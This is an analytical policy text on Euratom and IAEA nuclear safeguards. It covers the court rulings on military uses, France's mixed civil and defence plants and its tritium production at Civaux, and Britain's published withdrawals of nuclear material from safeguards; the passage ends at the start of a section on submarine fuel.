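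The court can still decide whether a use is civil or military, and sometimes it would have to. Agence Europe reported in April 2003 that Britain described the work at Devonport as military although a private contractor did it. In the Tireless case, the court treated the repair of a navy's submarine as military use and looked to the source of the nuclear energy, which suggests that Britain was right. But nobody in either case disputed that the reactor was military, so the judgments give little guidance on a plant that serves civil and military customers with the same equipment.

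### What the Court left open

In both judgments the Court stressed the importance of protecting health and the environment from nuclear energy, including its military uses. It added that, since Euratom provided no instrument for this, suitable measures were possible under the EC Treaty. Nuclear Engineering International took this to mean that the Commission could, with support from the Council of Ministers, demand the Jason data again under another power. But the passage that Verdú Baeza quotes from the Tireless judgment refers to adopting measures, which suggests new legislation rather than a second demand under existing law.

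The legal support for this route was modest. The Court cited a 1990 judgment, which had held only that trade measures could take account of the danger from radioactive contamination. The Chernobyl food judgment of 1991, which the Court did not cite on this point, had put protection against radiation under Euratom. Wolf, in *Euratom, the European Court of Justice, and the Limits of Nuclear Integration* (2011), objects more generally to the idea that EC law applies wherever Euratom has a gap. He regards Euratom as a self-contained regime with the same rank as the other founding treaties. His objection has less force here because Euratom can hardly claim exclusive control over military activities that the Court has placed outside it.

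Geelhoed also thought that member states still had to report the overall levels of radioactivity in their air, water and soil to the Commission after the Jason judgment. Those levels, which member states must monitor, include radioactivity from military sources, but the reports would not identify the military share.

A law on military radiation made under the EC Treaty would also have been subject to that treaty's defence clauses. A government that wanted to withhold its waste data would have had to invoke one of those clauses, and the Court could have examined whether it applied.

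## France: civil and military material on the same sites

France has built civil and military nuclear plants side by side. At Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, a civil enrichment plant stands next to the closed works that made highly enriched uranium for French weapons. Further down the valley, at Marcoule, the UP1 plant separated plutonium from military reactor fuel and later from power station fuel as well. Article 39 of the Commission's 2025 safeguards regulation sets out a procedure for establishing what inspectors may count at sites like these.

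### Assigned, liable to be assigned, and civil

Under Article 39, the regulation does not apply to nuclear material that France has "assigned to meet defence requirements", or to plants and parts of plants assigned in the same way. France decides what to assign, and the article gives the Commission no veto.

This exclusion starts earlier than the one in Article 84 of the treaty, which, as worded, exempts material only once special processing begins. Under Article 39 of the regulation, France could buy 10 tonnes of natural uranium for warheads and remove it from the Commission's accounts by assigning it to defence while it was still in storage. A regulation ranks below the treaty, so strictly "assigned" should exempt no more than Article 84 does. But the Court's rulings on Jason and HMS Tireless make the wider wording harder to challenge.

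A second group is material and plants "liable to be assigned" to defence. For these, the Commission and France agree how far the regulation applies and by what procedures. Article 39 does not define "liable" or require the two sides to publish their terms, so an outsider cannot tell from the article how much material is in this group. On a broad reading, it could include any French uranium that no foreign supplier has restricted to peaceful use. The article still requires that the agreed procedures allow inspectors to safeguard civil material and check that it is used as declared.

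All other material is civil, and the ordinary accounting rules apply to it even in a *mixed installation*. This is a plant that also handles material that has been, or may be, assigned to defence. Article 39 distinguishes plants that alternate between civil and defence work from plants that do both at once.

| Plant | Technical description | Civil material | Defence material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil only | Full | Full account | None present |
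| Alternates between civil material and material liable to be assigned | Full | Full account | On agreed terms |
| Handles both at once | Full, except for national-security secrets | Full account | Outside if assigned, on agreed terms if only liable to be |
| Assigned to defence | None | None expected | Outside |

The European Commission's questionnaire for the technical description of a fuel factory asks for the flow of material, the capacity of the stores, the measurement points, the length of each production campaign and how fast the plant generates waste. The Commission then issues rules for that plant, which set the boundaries of its balance areas, among other things. Inspectors at an alternating plant therefore know its layout and capacity even for the months in which they do not see its full accounts.

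### Two accounts in one plant

Civil and defence material are harder to account for separately than Article 39 suggests, because both can pass through the same equipment. Suppose a plant processes defence uranium until March and then switches to civil uranium. The operator empties the equipment, but 3 kg of defence uranium remains inside. During the civil campaign, the plant receives 1,000 kg of civil uranium, the 3 kg comes loose, and the plant ships 1,003 kg, so the civil account shows a surplus of 3 kg.

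The opposite error is more worrying. If 3 kg of civil uranium is still in the pipes when the next defence campaign begins, it can leave with the defence product. The civil account is then 3 kg short, and the Commission has access only on agreed terms to the records that would explain why. An inspector would therefore want a thorough clean-out and a physical inventory at every changeover, more than at any other time.

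A plant that handles civil and defence material together must also divide its losses between the two accounts. If it takes in 600 kg of civil plutonium and 400 kg of defence plutonium in a year, and its products and remaining stock come to 990 kg, then 10 kg is unaccounted for. An even-handed operator would assign 6 kg of this to the civil account and 4 kg to the defence account. An operator favouring the weapons programme could assign all 10 kg to the civil account, and the programme would gain 4 kg, half of the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium.

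The inspector would see a civil shortage of 1.7 per cent. If measurement error has a standard deviation of one per cent, a shortage at least that large would arise by chance about one year in twenty, so it would be suspicious but not proof. Figures for the whole plant would reveal the trick by showing that the defence account had no loss. Measuring the civil batches separately would also reveal it, and this is the more important remedy because the national-security exceptions may block access to the whole-plant figures.

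Inspectors normally check entries in the accounts against shipping documents. To protect secrecy, Article 39 also provides that the Commission and France may agree, case by case, to show inspectors "specific records" instead. These records can leave out a military destination or a route. They are weaker evidence than ordinary shipping documents because someone prepared them for the inspector rather than for a commercial purpose.

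### What changed after 1976

The scheme dates from the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 3227/76* (1976). Article 35, which applied to France and Britain, contained the same two defence categories, the same two kinds of mixed installation and the same full account of civil material. The Commission kept the scheme in a new regulation adopted in 2005, two months before the Court ruled in the Jason case. The 2025 regulation is therefore the first full rewrite since the Court placed military uses outside the treaty. It keeps the civil material in mixed installations under safeguards, although the drafters could have used the judgment to exempt those installations altogether.

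The 2025 article is stricter than the 1976 text in some places. It adds the sentence that protects inspectors' work on civil material, extends the rules for mixed installations to places that only store both kinds of material, and requires the agreed procedures to cover plants being decommissioned. Material can appear at old weapons plants long after production has ended, because workers recover residues as they dismantle the equipment. The clause on substitute records is also new, but it loosens the rules.

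Reporting of trade with other member states has improved more clearly. In 1976 a German company had to notify the Commission before it sent a large consignment to France or received one from there. French companies did not have to do the same for their trade with other member states. British companies did, because Britain had just signed an agreement with the IAEA and France had not. Today French operators must give advance notice of both shipments and receipts.

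The duty applies above one *effective kilogram*, a unit that weights material by its usefulness for weapons. One effective kilogram is 1 kg of plutonium, 625 kg of power-station fuel enriched to 4 per cent, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The Commission must receive the notice at least eight working days before the sender packs the material. Consignments to the same country count together over any twelve months, so splitting a delivery does not avoid the duty. Material sent from Germany to France moves from a country where the IAEA safeguards all civil nuclear material to one where it selects what to inspect, so a gap at this border would weaken both systems.

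### Which French plants the account covers

Apart from mining, French civil industry covers the whole fuel cycle, and Euratom safeguards follow the material through it.

| Stage | Main French plants | How the account works |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Georges Besse II at Tricastin | Operators measure uranium in the feed, the product and the waste |
| Fuel fabrication | Romans-sur-Isère for uranium fuel, Melox at Marcoule for mixed uranium and plutonium fuel | Measured powder goes in, numbered fuel assemblies come out |
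| Power generation | EDF's 57 reactors | Operators count assemblies and calculate the plutonium that forms inside them |
| Reprocessing | La Hague in Normandy | Assemblies arrive as items, and the plant measures the plutonium it separates |

The reactors have the simplest accounts, but operators calculate the plutonium in spent fuel because nobody weighs it while the fuel is in the reactor's storage pond. The 1976 regulation let them report a calculated amount, due by the time the fuel left the reactor's balance area, and they still have to explain in the current questionnaire how they determine it. The La Hague plant dissolves the fuel and can measure the plutonium directly, which tests the earlier calculation.

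La Hague matters most for proliferation because it separates plutonium. Inspectors have an easier task at reactors, where they check that the right number of assemblies is present and that nobody has tampered with them. Inspection effort per plant is a poor measure of coverage because a few bulk plants need close attention, while dozens of reactors need comparatively little.

Article 39 exempts France from three additional duties that operators have in the other 26 member states. Those operators must supply a general description of the whole site, give 200 days' notice before they process old nuclear waste to recover material, and report when they move waste that contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The regulation links these duties to the additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA wider access to information in those states. At Tricastin or Marcoule, the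 Commission therefore receives a description of the civil plant but has no right under these rules to a description of the rest of the site.

### The 1978 agreement and freedom of use

France's voluntary-offer agreement with Euratom and the IAEA dates from 27 July 1978. It added IAEA inspections to Euratom's for the civil material that France offers, but left France free to use its own material for defence.

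Euratom safeguards apply to French-owned civil plutonium from the moment La Hague separates it. If the plutonium is not covered by a commitment to a foreign supplier, the Commission cannot forbid France from later assigning it to defence, though the operator must record the decrease. Article 39 does not require either side to publish that entry, but Britain has published a list of its own withdrawals.

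France does not have this freedom over the entire stock. Some of the plutonium at La Hague belongs to foreign customers, and some uranium comes from suppliers that insist on peaceful use. To enforce these conditions, the Commission requires operators to report separately the material covered by each supplier's conditions, although they may physically mix it with other material.

Both the agreement and Article 39 regulate the movement of nuclear material from civil to military use, but a civil plant can also support the nuclear arsenal without any such movement.

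### Tritium from Civaux

On 18 March 2024 the French armed forces minister visited Civaux, a power station with two large reactors south of Poitiers, and announced that it would help to produce tritium for nuclear weapons. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the yield of a warhead. It has a half-life of 12.3 years, so a stock loses about 5.5 per cent each year. France stopped producing plutonium for weapons in the 1990s and can rely on its existing stock, but it has to keep replacing its tritium even if the number of warheads stays the same.

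EDF (2024), the state-owned company that runs the plant, described the process in a note for the public. The atomic energy commission, the CEA, supplies rods of ceramic containing lithium-6, sealed in a double metal casing. During refuelling, workers insert the rods into empty guide tubes in the fuel assemblies. Each reactor holds 205 assemblies. Control rods occupy the guide tubes in 73 of them, which leaves 132 that could take lithium. EDF plans to use a small part of this space.

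While the reactor runs, neutrons strike the lithium and turn some of it into tritium and helium. At the next refuelling, EDF removes the rods and hands them to the CEA, which extracts the tritium at its own sites and uses it for defence. EDF therefore says the service involves no military production at Civaux.

### Why the account still balances

Neither lithium nor tritium is nuclear material under the Euratom Treaty. The Council can add other fissile materials to the treaty's definition, but tritium is not fissile. The rods therefore do not appear in the account.

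If EDF replaces 70 of the 205 assemblies at a refuelling, it records 70 in and 70 out, the inspector counts 205 in the core, and the material unaccounted for is zero. The result is the same whether the guide tubes contain lithium or water. No uranium has left the civil stock, so Article 39's rules on assigned material do not apply either. A reactor operator can provide neutrons to a military customer, just as a chip operator can provide computing time, without moving anything that an inspector counts.

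The Commission might still learn about the rods from the technical description. Its questionnaire for reactors asks for the purpose of the installation and for a diagram of the core that includes control and experimental assemblies. A complete answer would probably mention a permanent lithium service, but it would only describe the service, and the Commission would have no quantity to check at the end of the year.

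The test of declared use is harder to apply. If EDF declares that its fuel is for generating electricity, and the same fuel also makes tritium, the declaration is arguably incomplete. But the uranium still generates electricity, as declared, and the tritium comes from lithium. EDF could avoid the dispute by declaring both uses, since the test does not require a peaceful purpose.

The Court's judgments also don't clearly place the plant outside the treaty. In the Tireless case, the Court looked at the source of the nuclear energy, which was a submarine's reactor. At Civaux, the source is a commercial power reactor that mainly produces electricity. The treaty's rules on safeguards and radioactive waste should therefore still apply there, though not at the military site where the CEA extracts the gas.

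### The position in 2025 and 2026

EDF planned to submit its application to the safety authority in September 2024 and start trials in 2025, after a review it expected over the winter. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *France to produce tritium for nuclear weapons in EDF civilian nuclear reactors* (2024) likewise reported that the first test assemblies would be loaded during a scheduled refuelling in 2025.

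It is not clear whether that happened. EDF's *Rapport annuel d’information du public relatif aux installations nucléaires de base* (2026) lists seven administrative procedures that Civaux began in 2025, on matters such as a pump, a waste store and the emergency plan. None concerns lithium. This is weak evidence of a delay, because an application made on schedule in 2024 would not appear in the list.

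According to the same report, inspectors visited work on reactor 1 during its shutdown in October 2025 and returned in early November to check the reactor before it restarted. Révolution Énergétique's *Nucléaire : la corrosion sous contrainte n’est plus un problème selon l’ASNR* gives February 2027 as the reactor's next planned shutdown. The CEA will normally have to wait until then to collect any test rods that EDF loaded in autumn 2025. If EDF loaded none, that shutdown is also the next planned opportunity to load them.

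Reactor 2 was also shut for part of 2025. In June, EDF reported faults in two welds of the reactor's cooling system, one caused by corrosion and the other by thermal fatigue. Gazette nucléaire (2025), a bulletin critical of the industry, reproduced EDF's notice. The faults are unrelated to lithium, but they gave the plant's engineers other work in the year set aside for the trials.

The plant's legal status has not changed. In its report on 2025, the safety authority, ASNR, still lists both reactors as basic nuclear installations, the French category for large civil plants.

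### A second source or a blurred line

The government's main argument is security of supply. EDF's head of nuclear production, Etienne Dutheil, said the state wanted a second source besides the CEA so that future leaders could keep all options open (Bloomberg, *EDF to Produce Radioactive Material for France’s Nuclear Weapons*, 2024). The argument has some force because the material decays. A country cannot build up a reserve that lasts for decades, and if it has only one production route, its stock could shrink during a long breakdown. Using existing reactors also spares France the cost of building another military one, and EDF expects no effect on electricity production.

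It is less certain that Civaux will remain a backup. FNEM-FO (2024), the energy branch of the trade union Force Ouvrière, said the state had requested a permanent service. France has since decided to enlarge its arsenal, and Cartier (2026), in *Les cocottes de Valduc peuvent-elles fournir suffisamment de matières*, asks whether Valduc, the CEA's weapons site in Burgundy, can provide enough material for the increase. More warheads of the same design would need proportionately more tritium, so Civaux, which France introduced as a reserve, could become part of the regular supply.

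The main objection in principle is that the plan weakens the separation between civil and military nuclear energy. Inspectors and foreign governments rely on the civil label to tell them what a plant is for, and at Civaux it would describe only the plant's uranium. Other states could cite the French example to justify giving a power reactor a secondary military task. The government can answer that France is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and breaks no rule by making tritium, and that the United States already makes it in power reactors. That answer addresses legality, but the civil label would still not show whether a plant contributes to weapons.

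Keeping the two reactors under a civil label helps the account, because their uranium and the plutonium that forms in it could have left Euratom safeguards if France had assigned the reactors to defence. Under the present arrangement, the Commission still accounts for all of their nuclear material, although it does not monitor the military service they provide.

### Suppliers' conditions

Suppliers could impose a restriction that Euratom does not. EDF buys uranium abroad, and some exporting countries permit its use only for peaceful purposes. Whether such a condition rules out tritium production depends on its wording. A clause that covers only the uranium and any plutonium made from it probably would not rule it out, because tritium comes from neither. A clause that forbids use for "any military purpose" is harder to reconcile with using the uranium as fuel to produce neutrons for a weapons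 programme.

American practice supports the stricter view. The International Panel on Fissile Materials notes that the United States irradiates lithium to make tritium in reactors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, and that the uranium fuel for these reactors must be free of peaceful-use commitments to other countries. This policy does not bind France, but it shows that a nuclear-weapon state has treated the use of neutrons to make tritium as a military use of the fuel.

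France could follow the same policy without much difficulty. Civaux makes up less than a twentieth of EDF's reactor capacity, so EDF would need only a modest supply of unrestricted uranium, and it might not have to move any. Since December 2025, the Commission's regulation has included a form for requesting an *exchange of obligations*, which swaps, on paper, the conditions attached to two equal quantities of similar material. If Civaux held 20 tonnes of restricted fuel and another plant held 20 tonnes of equivalent unrestricted fuel, the Commission could authorise the swap without either being moved.

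Such an exchange would satisfy a supplier that cares about the total amount of uranium available for military purposes. It would do less for a supplier that objects to its own uranium being in a reactor that makes tritium, because the same atoms would still be in the reactor. In either case, separate records for each supplier's material would let the Commission check which conditions apply to the fuel at Civaux.

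## Britain: withdrawals of nuclear material from safeguards, 1978 to 2025

Under Euratom, Britain, like France, could keep its withdrawals from safeguards secret, and its ministers repeatedly refused to give details between 1985 and 1991. But since 2000, the government and then the nuclear regulator have published the material, weight and purpose of the withdrawals.

### Notice without consent

Britain joined Euratom in 1973. Its agreement with Euratom and the IAEA, whose text is in the IAEA's *Accord en date du 6 septembre 1976* (1978), came into force on 14 August 1978. Britain accepted safeguards on its civil material, with exclusions for national security only. It could make an exclusion by deleting a whole plant from the list it gave the inspectors, or by leaving the plant on the list and withdrawing material under Article 14.

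Article 14 required Britain to notify both Euratom and the IAEA before it withdrew material from safeguards, but gave neither body the power to refuse. Britain also had to notify them if the material later became available for safeguards. The normal notice of a withdrawal was ten days, according to the energy minister Michael Spicer in Hansard (1989), although the detailed arrangements for a plant could set a different period. Ten days could give an inspector time to weigh or sample a consignment before it left, so that the civil accounts recorded a checked figure.

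The agreement barred the IAEA from publishing what it learned, except for summaries that its board could release with consent. This rule did not bind Britain, which later published its own figures, so Britain chose the secrecy of the 1980s.

### From refusal to a count of 571

Most of the early disclosures came in written answers to members of Parliament. In July 1985 Paddy Ashdown asked whether Britain had withdrawn plutonium from safeguards for defence purposes. Alastair Goodlad, an energy minister, confirmed that it had, but said the plutonium "did not come from civil reactors" (Hansard, 1985). He declined to give details because Euratom and the IAEA received them in strict confidence.

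In 1986 another member asked whether any material had left Euratom's ownership, which under Article 86 of the treaty covers safeguarded plutonium and enriched uranium. Goodlad replied that material had "on occasion" left Euratom safeguards for national-security reasons, but he did not say who owned it afterwards (Hansard, *Nuclear Materials*).

Spicer disclosed a little more in June 1989. He said in Hansard (1989) that some material had gone to unsafeguarded plants for processing and then returned. Other withdrawals were permanent, and he would not describe them. Ministers again refused to give details in Hansard (1990) and Hansard (1991).

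The trade department released the numbers after Llew Smith, a Labour MP, began to question it. Its minister, Tim Eggar, reported 46 notifications since January 1990 (Hansard, 1993). On 11 January 1994, he put the total since May 1979 at 571 (Hansard, *Safeguards Agreement*). He said most of them covered either material sent to Ministry of Defence sites for processing and then returned, or permanent transfers of minor items such as depleted uranium for shielding.

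Eggar's two answers together imply about 525 notifications between May 1979 and the end of 1989, or nearly one a week. Goodlad had said this happened "on occasion", which suggests a lower rate. Notifications fell to about one a month in the early 1990s.

Two weeks after the second answer, Smith (1994), in *International Proliferation Consequences Of Thorp*, proposed a parliamentary motion about Thorp, a new reprocessing plant at Sellafield. He cited the 571 withdrawals to challenge the government's claim that the plant would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The number is weak evidence for his case, because a notification for a milligram counts as much as one for 100 kg. Eggar's description was not fully reassuring either, because it covered only a majority of the withdrawals, which could be as few as 286.

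Eggar told Smith on 1 February that 70 of the notifications involved plutonium (Hansard, 1994). Some covered small samples for analysis or research. The others were part of transactions that moved plutonium temporarily into or out of the civil cycle, with no net transfer out of safeguards.

This may explain Goodlad's 1985 answer. Plutonium from a military reactor would normally come under safeguards only if the defence side had passed it to the civil side, so he may have been describing the return of plutonium that the defence side had lent.

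But the military side can gain from an exchange even when the net transfer is zero. Weapon designers prefer plutonium with little of the isotope plutonium-240, and Britain classes anything with more than 8 per cent as reactor-grade. Suppose a weapons site took 50 kg of weapon-grade plutonium from a civil store and gave back 50 kg of reactor-grade plutonium. The net weight withdrawn from safeguards would be zero. None of the ministers' answers suggests that this happened, but Eggar gave no weights or grades that would rule it out.

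### The 1998 review

By July 1998 the number of notifications had reached 591, according to the trade minister John Battle in Hansard. That month the government published its Strategic Defence Review, a reassessment of Britain's armed forces that ended much of the secrecy about the military stock. The IAEA's *Communication Received From the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1998) contains the British statement, which for the first time gave the total held outside safeguards.

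| Material | Held outside safeguards | Moved or due to move under safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 7.6 tonnes | 4.4 tonnes |
| Highly enriched uranium | 21.9 tonnes | None |
| Other uranium | 15,000 tonnes | Over 9,000 tonnes |

Britain kept all of its highly enriched uranium outside safeguards because the uranium no longer needed for weapons would fuel submarines. Of the surplus plutonium, 0.3 tonnes was weapon-grade. The other 4.1 tonnes came under safeguards in July and August 1998, according to the defence minister Lewis Moonie (Hansard, 2000). That is more than 500 significant quantities of 8 kg each.

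The government also decided that in future it would withdraw only small quantities of material unsuitable for nuclear explosives, use none of it in weapons, and publish information on the withdrawals. The defence secretary, George Robertson, added in Hansard (1998) that it would publish this information once a year and never in advance.

Britain kept its legal right to withdraw material. Smith asked the government to negotiate the deletion of Article 14, but the trade minister, Kim Howells, refused and referred him to the policy (Hansard, *Nuclear Materials Safeguards*, 2000). A later government could therefore abandon the limit without amending the agreement, though it would still have to give notice of each withdrawal.

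### The paper of July 2000 and the yearly tables

Smith also asked for the quantities, origins and types of all material permanently withdrawn from safeguards. In a reply recorded in Hansard's *Nuclear Material*, Battle announced a study of past withdrawals. Howells placed the resulting paper in the House of Commons Library on 28 July 2000. According to his description in Hansard (2000), the paper has a table of notifications by year, type of material and quantity, with the reasons for withdrawal. It covers the years before and after the review. Hansard does not reproduce the table.

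Howells had already given the sources and destinations of material covered by 20 withdrawal notifications between May 1997 and the end of 1999 (Hansard, 2000). The material came from the Harwell research site, the National Physical Laboratory and three companies. It went to the weapons establishment at Aldermaston and three other defence sites, including the Devonport naval base.

The weapons establishment has tonnes of plutonium but buys milligrams from a civil laboratory. Howells explained that no plant outside safeguards made material in such small quantities and specialised forms. Laboratories need samples of precisely known composition to calibrate instruments, and civil suppliers sell them.

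The nuclear regulator, ONR, now publishes the figures in the format of the July 2000 paper. Its tables include *Withdrawals for 2018*, *Withdrawals for 2022* and *Withdrawals for 2025*.

| Year | Depleted uranium | Highly enriched uranium | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 516 kg | 1.6 g | Milligrams |
| 2022 | 454.3 kg | None | 43.85 g in one notification, micrograms in another |
| 2025 | 408 kg | None | Less than 1 mg, including uranium |

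Depleted uranium makes up almost all the weight and is the least worrying material in the table. It is dense and blocks radiation well, so manufacturers build it into containers for radioactive sources. Defence sites borrow the containers while they replace old sources. ONR classes these withdrawals as temporary, so the yearly figure does not represent a loss to the civil stock. A 16 kg container that was withdrawn five times would add 80 kg to the total.

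The 43.85 g of plutonium withdrawn in 2022 was far more than the micrograms and milligrams withdrawn in other years, but it was less than 1/180 of a significant quantity. ONR gives the purpose as analysis or research and development.

The number of notifications is a poor guide to how much material was withdrawn. ONR lists 29 notifications for 2025, while the average between May 1979 and January 1994 was about 39 a year. The counts are fairly close, but some of the earlier notifications were for plutonium transactions larger than samples, and the plutonium in the 2025 table weighs less than a milligram.

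### A supply that never entered the civil account

If the tables are accurate, Britain has kept to its 1998 policy in these years. The weapons programme obtained most of its plutonium without withdrawing any from safeguards, so low withdrawals are not evidence that the programme was small or inactive.

The programme had its own reactors at Calder Hall, on the Sellafield site, from 1956 and at Chapelcross, in Scotland, from 1958. The eight reactors supplied electricity to the national grid and produced plutonium for weapons. According to the UK Government's *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, the official history published in 2000, these reactors ran on uranium from unsafeguarded stocks once safeguards applied in Britain. Their plutonium was therefore outside the civil account from the start, and Britain could send it to Aldermaston without an Article 14 notice.

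When the weapons programme did not need plutonium, the operators ran the reactors for electricity or, at Chapelcross, for tritium. They left the fuel in for longer, which produced reactor-grade plutonium. The Ministry of Defence had no use for this in weapons, yet kept tonnes of it outside safeguards until 1998. According to the history, it did so because anyone who knew the reactors' capabilities and their reactor-grade output could have estimated how much weapon-grade plutonium they had made.

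This material was in much the same oxide form as the other plutonium that Sellafield had separated from this type of fuel, and the operator kept it apart only because it was not under safeguards.

Fuel from the military reactors also went through the same reprocessing plant as fuel from civil power stations. *The Legacy of Reprocessing in the United Kingdom* (Forwood, 2008) describes separate military and civil campaigns at the plant that opened in 1964. According to the official history, the first purpose of the campaigns was to keep weapon-grade plutonium pure. The operator credited each customer with plutonium according to how much fuel it had sent, and nobody can now trace the atoms from civil fuel, according to the same history. A statement that plutonium "did not come from civil reactors" may therefore be correct in the accounts even if some of the atoms did come from civil fuel.

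### Power-station plutonium and the exchanges with the United States

Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium to the United States under a 1958 defence agreement. In return it received 6.7 kg of tritium and 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for its defence programme. The two governments called these exchanges Barters A, B and C.

| Exchange | Years | Plutonium | Source |
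|---|---|---|---|
| Barter A | 1960–1969 | 0.5 tonnes | Military reactors |
| Barter B | 1964–1969 | 4.1 tonnes | Included some from civil power stations |
| Barter C | 1975–1979 | 0.8 tonnes | Military reactors |

In 1964 the United States pledged not to use plutonium from British civil reactors in weapons. According to the official history, it is extremely unlikely that any civil plutonium had reached America before then, because the first civil power station had started only in 1961 and its fuel needed time to be irradiated, cooled and reprocessed.

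The Ministry of Defence was less careful in its shorter account, *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, which reports an American assurance that no British plutonium sent since 1964 went into American weapons. This contradicts the full history, which acknowledges that the United States used some of the Barter C plutonium in weapons. The 1964 promise covered only civil plutonium.

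Even if the United States kept that promise, plutonium from power stations helped Britain obtain military material. The civil plutonium in Barter B could go to an American research reactor while the enriched uranium Britain received in return went to its defence programme. Most of this trade took place before Britain joined Euratom. Had safeguards applied, the civil accounts would have correctly shown an export of plutonium for peaceful use, and the uranium would have entered the defence programme, where Euratom did not count material.

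### A surplus of 0.29 tonnes

The official history also includes an attempt to close a material balance for Aldermaston over almost fifty years, based on an audit of annual accounts and delivery records, mostly from Sellafield, up to 31 March 1999.

| Line of the balance | Plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Recorded receipts | 16.83 |
| Recorded removals | −13.61 |
| Stock according to the books | 3.22 |
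| Actual stock | 3.51 |
| Surplus | 0.29 |

The government says the surplus is 1.7 per cent of all the plutonium received and considers that reasonable. However, the surplus is 9 per cent of the stock expected from the accounting records. It is about 36 significant quantities.

A surplus is less alarming than a shortage because no plutonium appears to be missing. But it is the net result of errors in both directions, so it can hide unrecorded removals. If the records omitted 390 kg of receipts and 100 kg of removals, the result would also be a surplus of 290 kg. According to the history, poor and incomplete records from the 1950s and early 1960s explain the surplus. That is plausible, because some deliveries have no identified source and the early transfer documents from Sellafield no longer exist.

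The records support a stock of roughly three to three and a half tonnes, but they cannot fix it to within a few hundred kilograms, so the Ministry of Defence overstates the result when it claims that the exercise strongly corroborates its declared stock. The more precise figure of 3.51 tonnes comes from the ministry's modern accounts, which the site operators keep and the ministry audits. No inspector from Euratom or the IAEA has checked those accounts.

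The history also starts late in the process, with plutonium arriving at or leaving Aldermaston. It does not compare these amounts with what the reactors should have produced or what the reprocessing plant separated. That comparison would be a better test because it would not rely only on delivery records.

The ministry warned against expecting too much from historical accounts. It doubted that any state with a weapons programme could ever account for all its past production without error.

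### Civil plutonium inside a weapons site

The weapons establishment at Aldermaston also did civil work. It made experimental fuel for reactor research and sent 2.82 tonnes of plutonium to the civil site at Winfrith and 0.22 tonnes to Dounreay. Aldermaston belonged to the Atomic Energy Authority until 1973, when the Ministry of Defence took it over. In the early years its managers saw no great significance in mixing civil and military work.

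After Britain joined Euratom, the civil plutonium at Aldermaston stayed outside safeguards. According to the official history, this was necessary to protect secret information and facilities on the site. The yearly tables show that about 490 kg, or 61 significant quantities, went from Aldermaston to the two civil sites from April 1973 onwards. Civil material in a French mixed installation stays in Euratom's account even beside defence work, but civil plutonium at Aldermaston was excluded because of its location, and Euratom could not track it until it left the site.

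The history uses these movements to argue that no civil plutonium ended up in weapons. Aldermaston sent 2,386 kg more to Winfrith, Dounreay and Harwell for civil work than it received from them. The government's conclusion may well be right, but this figure does not prove it, because most of Aldermaston's plutonium came from Sellafield and the history does not divide the Sellafield deliveries into civil and military. If Sellafield had supplied 3 tonnes for civil fuel and only 2.4 tonnes had gone on to the civil sites, 0.6 tonnes would have stayed at Aldermaston, and the net figure would be the same.

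### Euratom at Sellafield

Outside inspectors checked the civil accounts, and Sellafield took much of their time because it separated plutonium. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979) set out how Euratom and the IAEA would share the work in Britain. The two organisations would form joint teams at reprocessing and enrichment plants, and at plants that used significant amounts of plutonium. The inspectors would use common working papers and apply one agreed seal where both organisations needed one. Each organisation would receive a copy of all the data and draw its own conclusion.

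The draft included worked examples of the inspection effort required. For a plant that reprocessed fuel containing 1,000 kg of plutonium a year, it allowed 670 working days a year for Euratom's inspectors and 630 for the IAEA's. For a power station that ran on natural uranium, it allowed 50 and 48.

According to the UK Government's *Euratom exit factsheet*, the few facilities that the IAEA had selected before Britain left Euratom included the centrifuge enrichment plant at Capenhurst and parts of Sellafield that held separated plutonium.

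Until 1998 Euratom safeguards covered only part of the nuclear material at Sellafield. Unsafeguarded plutonium was kept in a separate store, and the plant reprocessed fuel from Chapelcross outside safeguards. After the 1998 review, Euratom accounted for that fuel from its arrival at Sellafield. Britain announced that all its planned reprocessing and enrichment would take place under safeguards, but reserved the right to resume production outside safeguards until a treaty banned it.

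The longest dispute at the site concerned B30, an old storage pond where spent fuel had corroded under water. The fuel was classed as civil, but high radiation and poor visibility prevented Euratom's inspectors from verifying the operator's figure for what the pond held. In 2004 the Commission formally required Britain to submit a plan to correct this. The dispute exposed a weakness in the civil account that was unrelated to the defence exclusion. There was no need to suspect a secret transfer to the weapons programme, since corroded fuel in a highly radioactive pond would be a poor source of plutonium.

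### After Euratom

An agreement between Britain and the IAEA replaced Britain's agreement with Euratom and the IAEA at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020. The IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021) keeps most of the old provisions, including the right to withdraw material for national security and the duty to give advance notice, but Britain now sends that notice only to the IAEA.

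Article 23 of the new agreement requires Britain to keep under safeguards at least as much material, of equivalent composition, as its other safeguards agreements with the IAEA would cover. Britain can therefore withdraw particular material covered by those agreements only if enough similar material remains under the new one.

The larger change is that Britain now has to run its own accounting system, through ONR, in place of the Commission's. The IAEA checks that system, but routinely only at the facilities it selects. At any other civil plant, the inspectors who check the operator's records now work for ONR.

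This also weakens the check on the withdrawal tables. If a supplier notified a withdrawal of 5 g of plutonium but sent 5 kg to Aldermaston, its next physical inventory would be almost 5 kg short, and an inspector could find the gap by counting the stock, without entering the weapons site. When Britain was in Euratom, the Commission could send that inspector. In 2000, as Howells told Smith, the IAEA had selected none of the five suppliers for routine inspection. Unless the IAEA selects such a supplier today, Britain both reports the withdrawals and provides the only inspectors who routinely check them.

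## Submarine fuel: an exemption with conditions attached

Countries without nuclear weapons can also take nuclear material out of IAEA safeguards for military use, as long as they do not make nuclear explosives from it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans them from building nuclear weapons but not from powering submarines with reactors. It requires safeguards only on material in peaceful activities, so it does not require them on submarine fuel. Britain, as a nuclear-weapon state, only had to give notice of its withdrawals, but a country without nuclear weapons must also make an arrangement with the IAEA and tell it how much material is exempt.

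### The conditions in paragraph 14

These conditions come from paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement from the early 1970s. The paragraph does not mention submarines and applies whenever a state "intends to exercise its discretion" to use safeguarded material in a nuclear activity that does not require safeguards.

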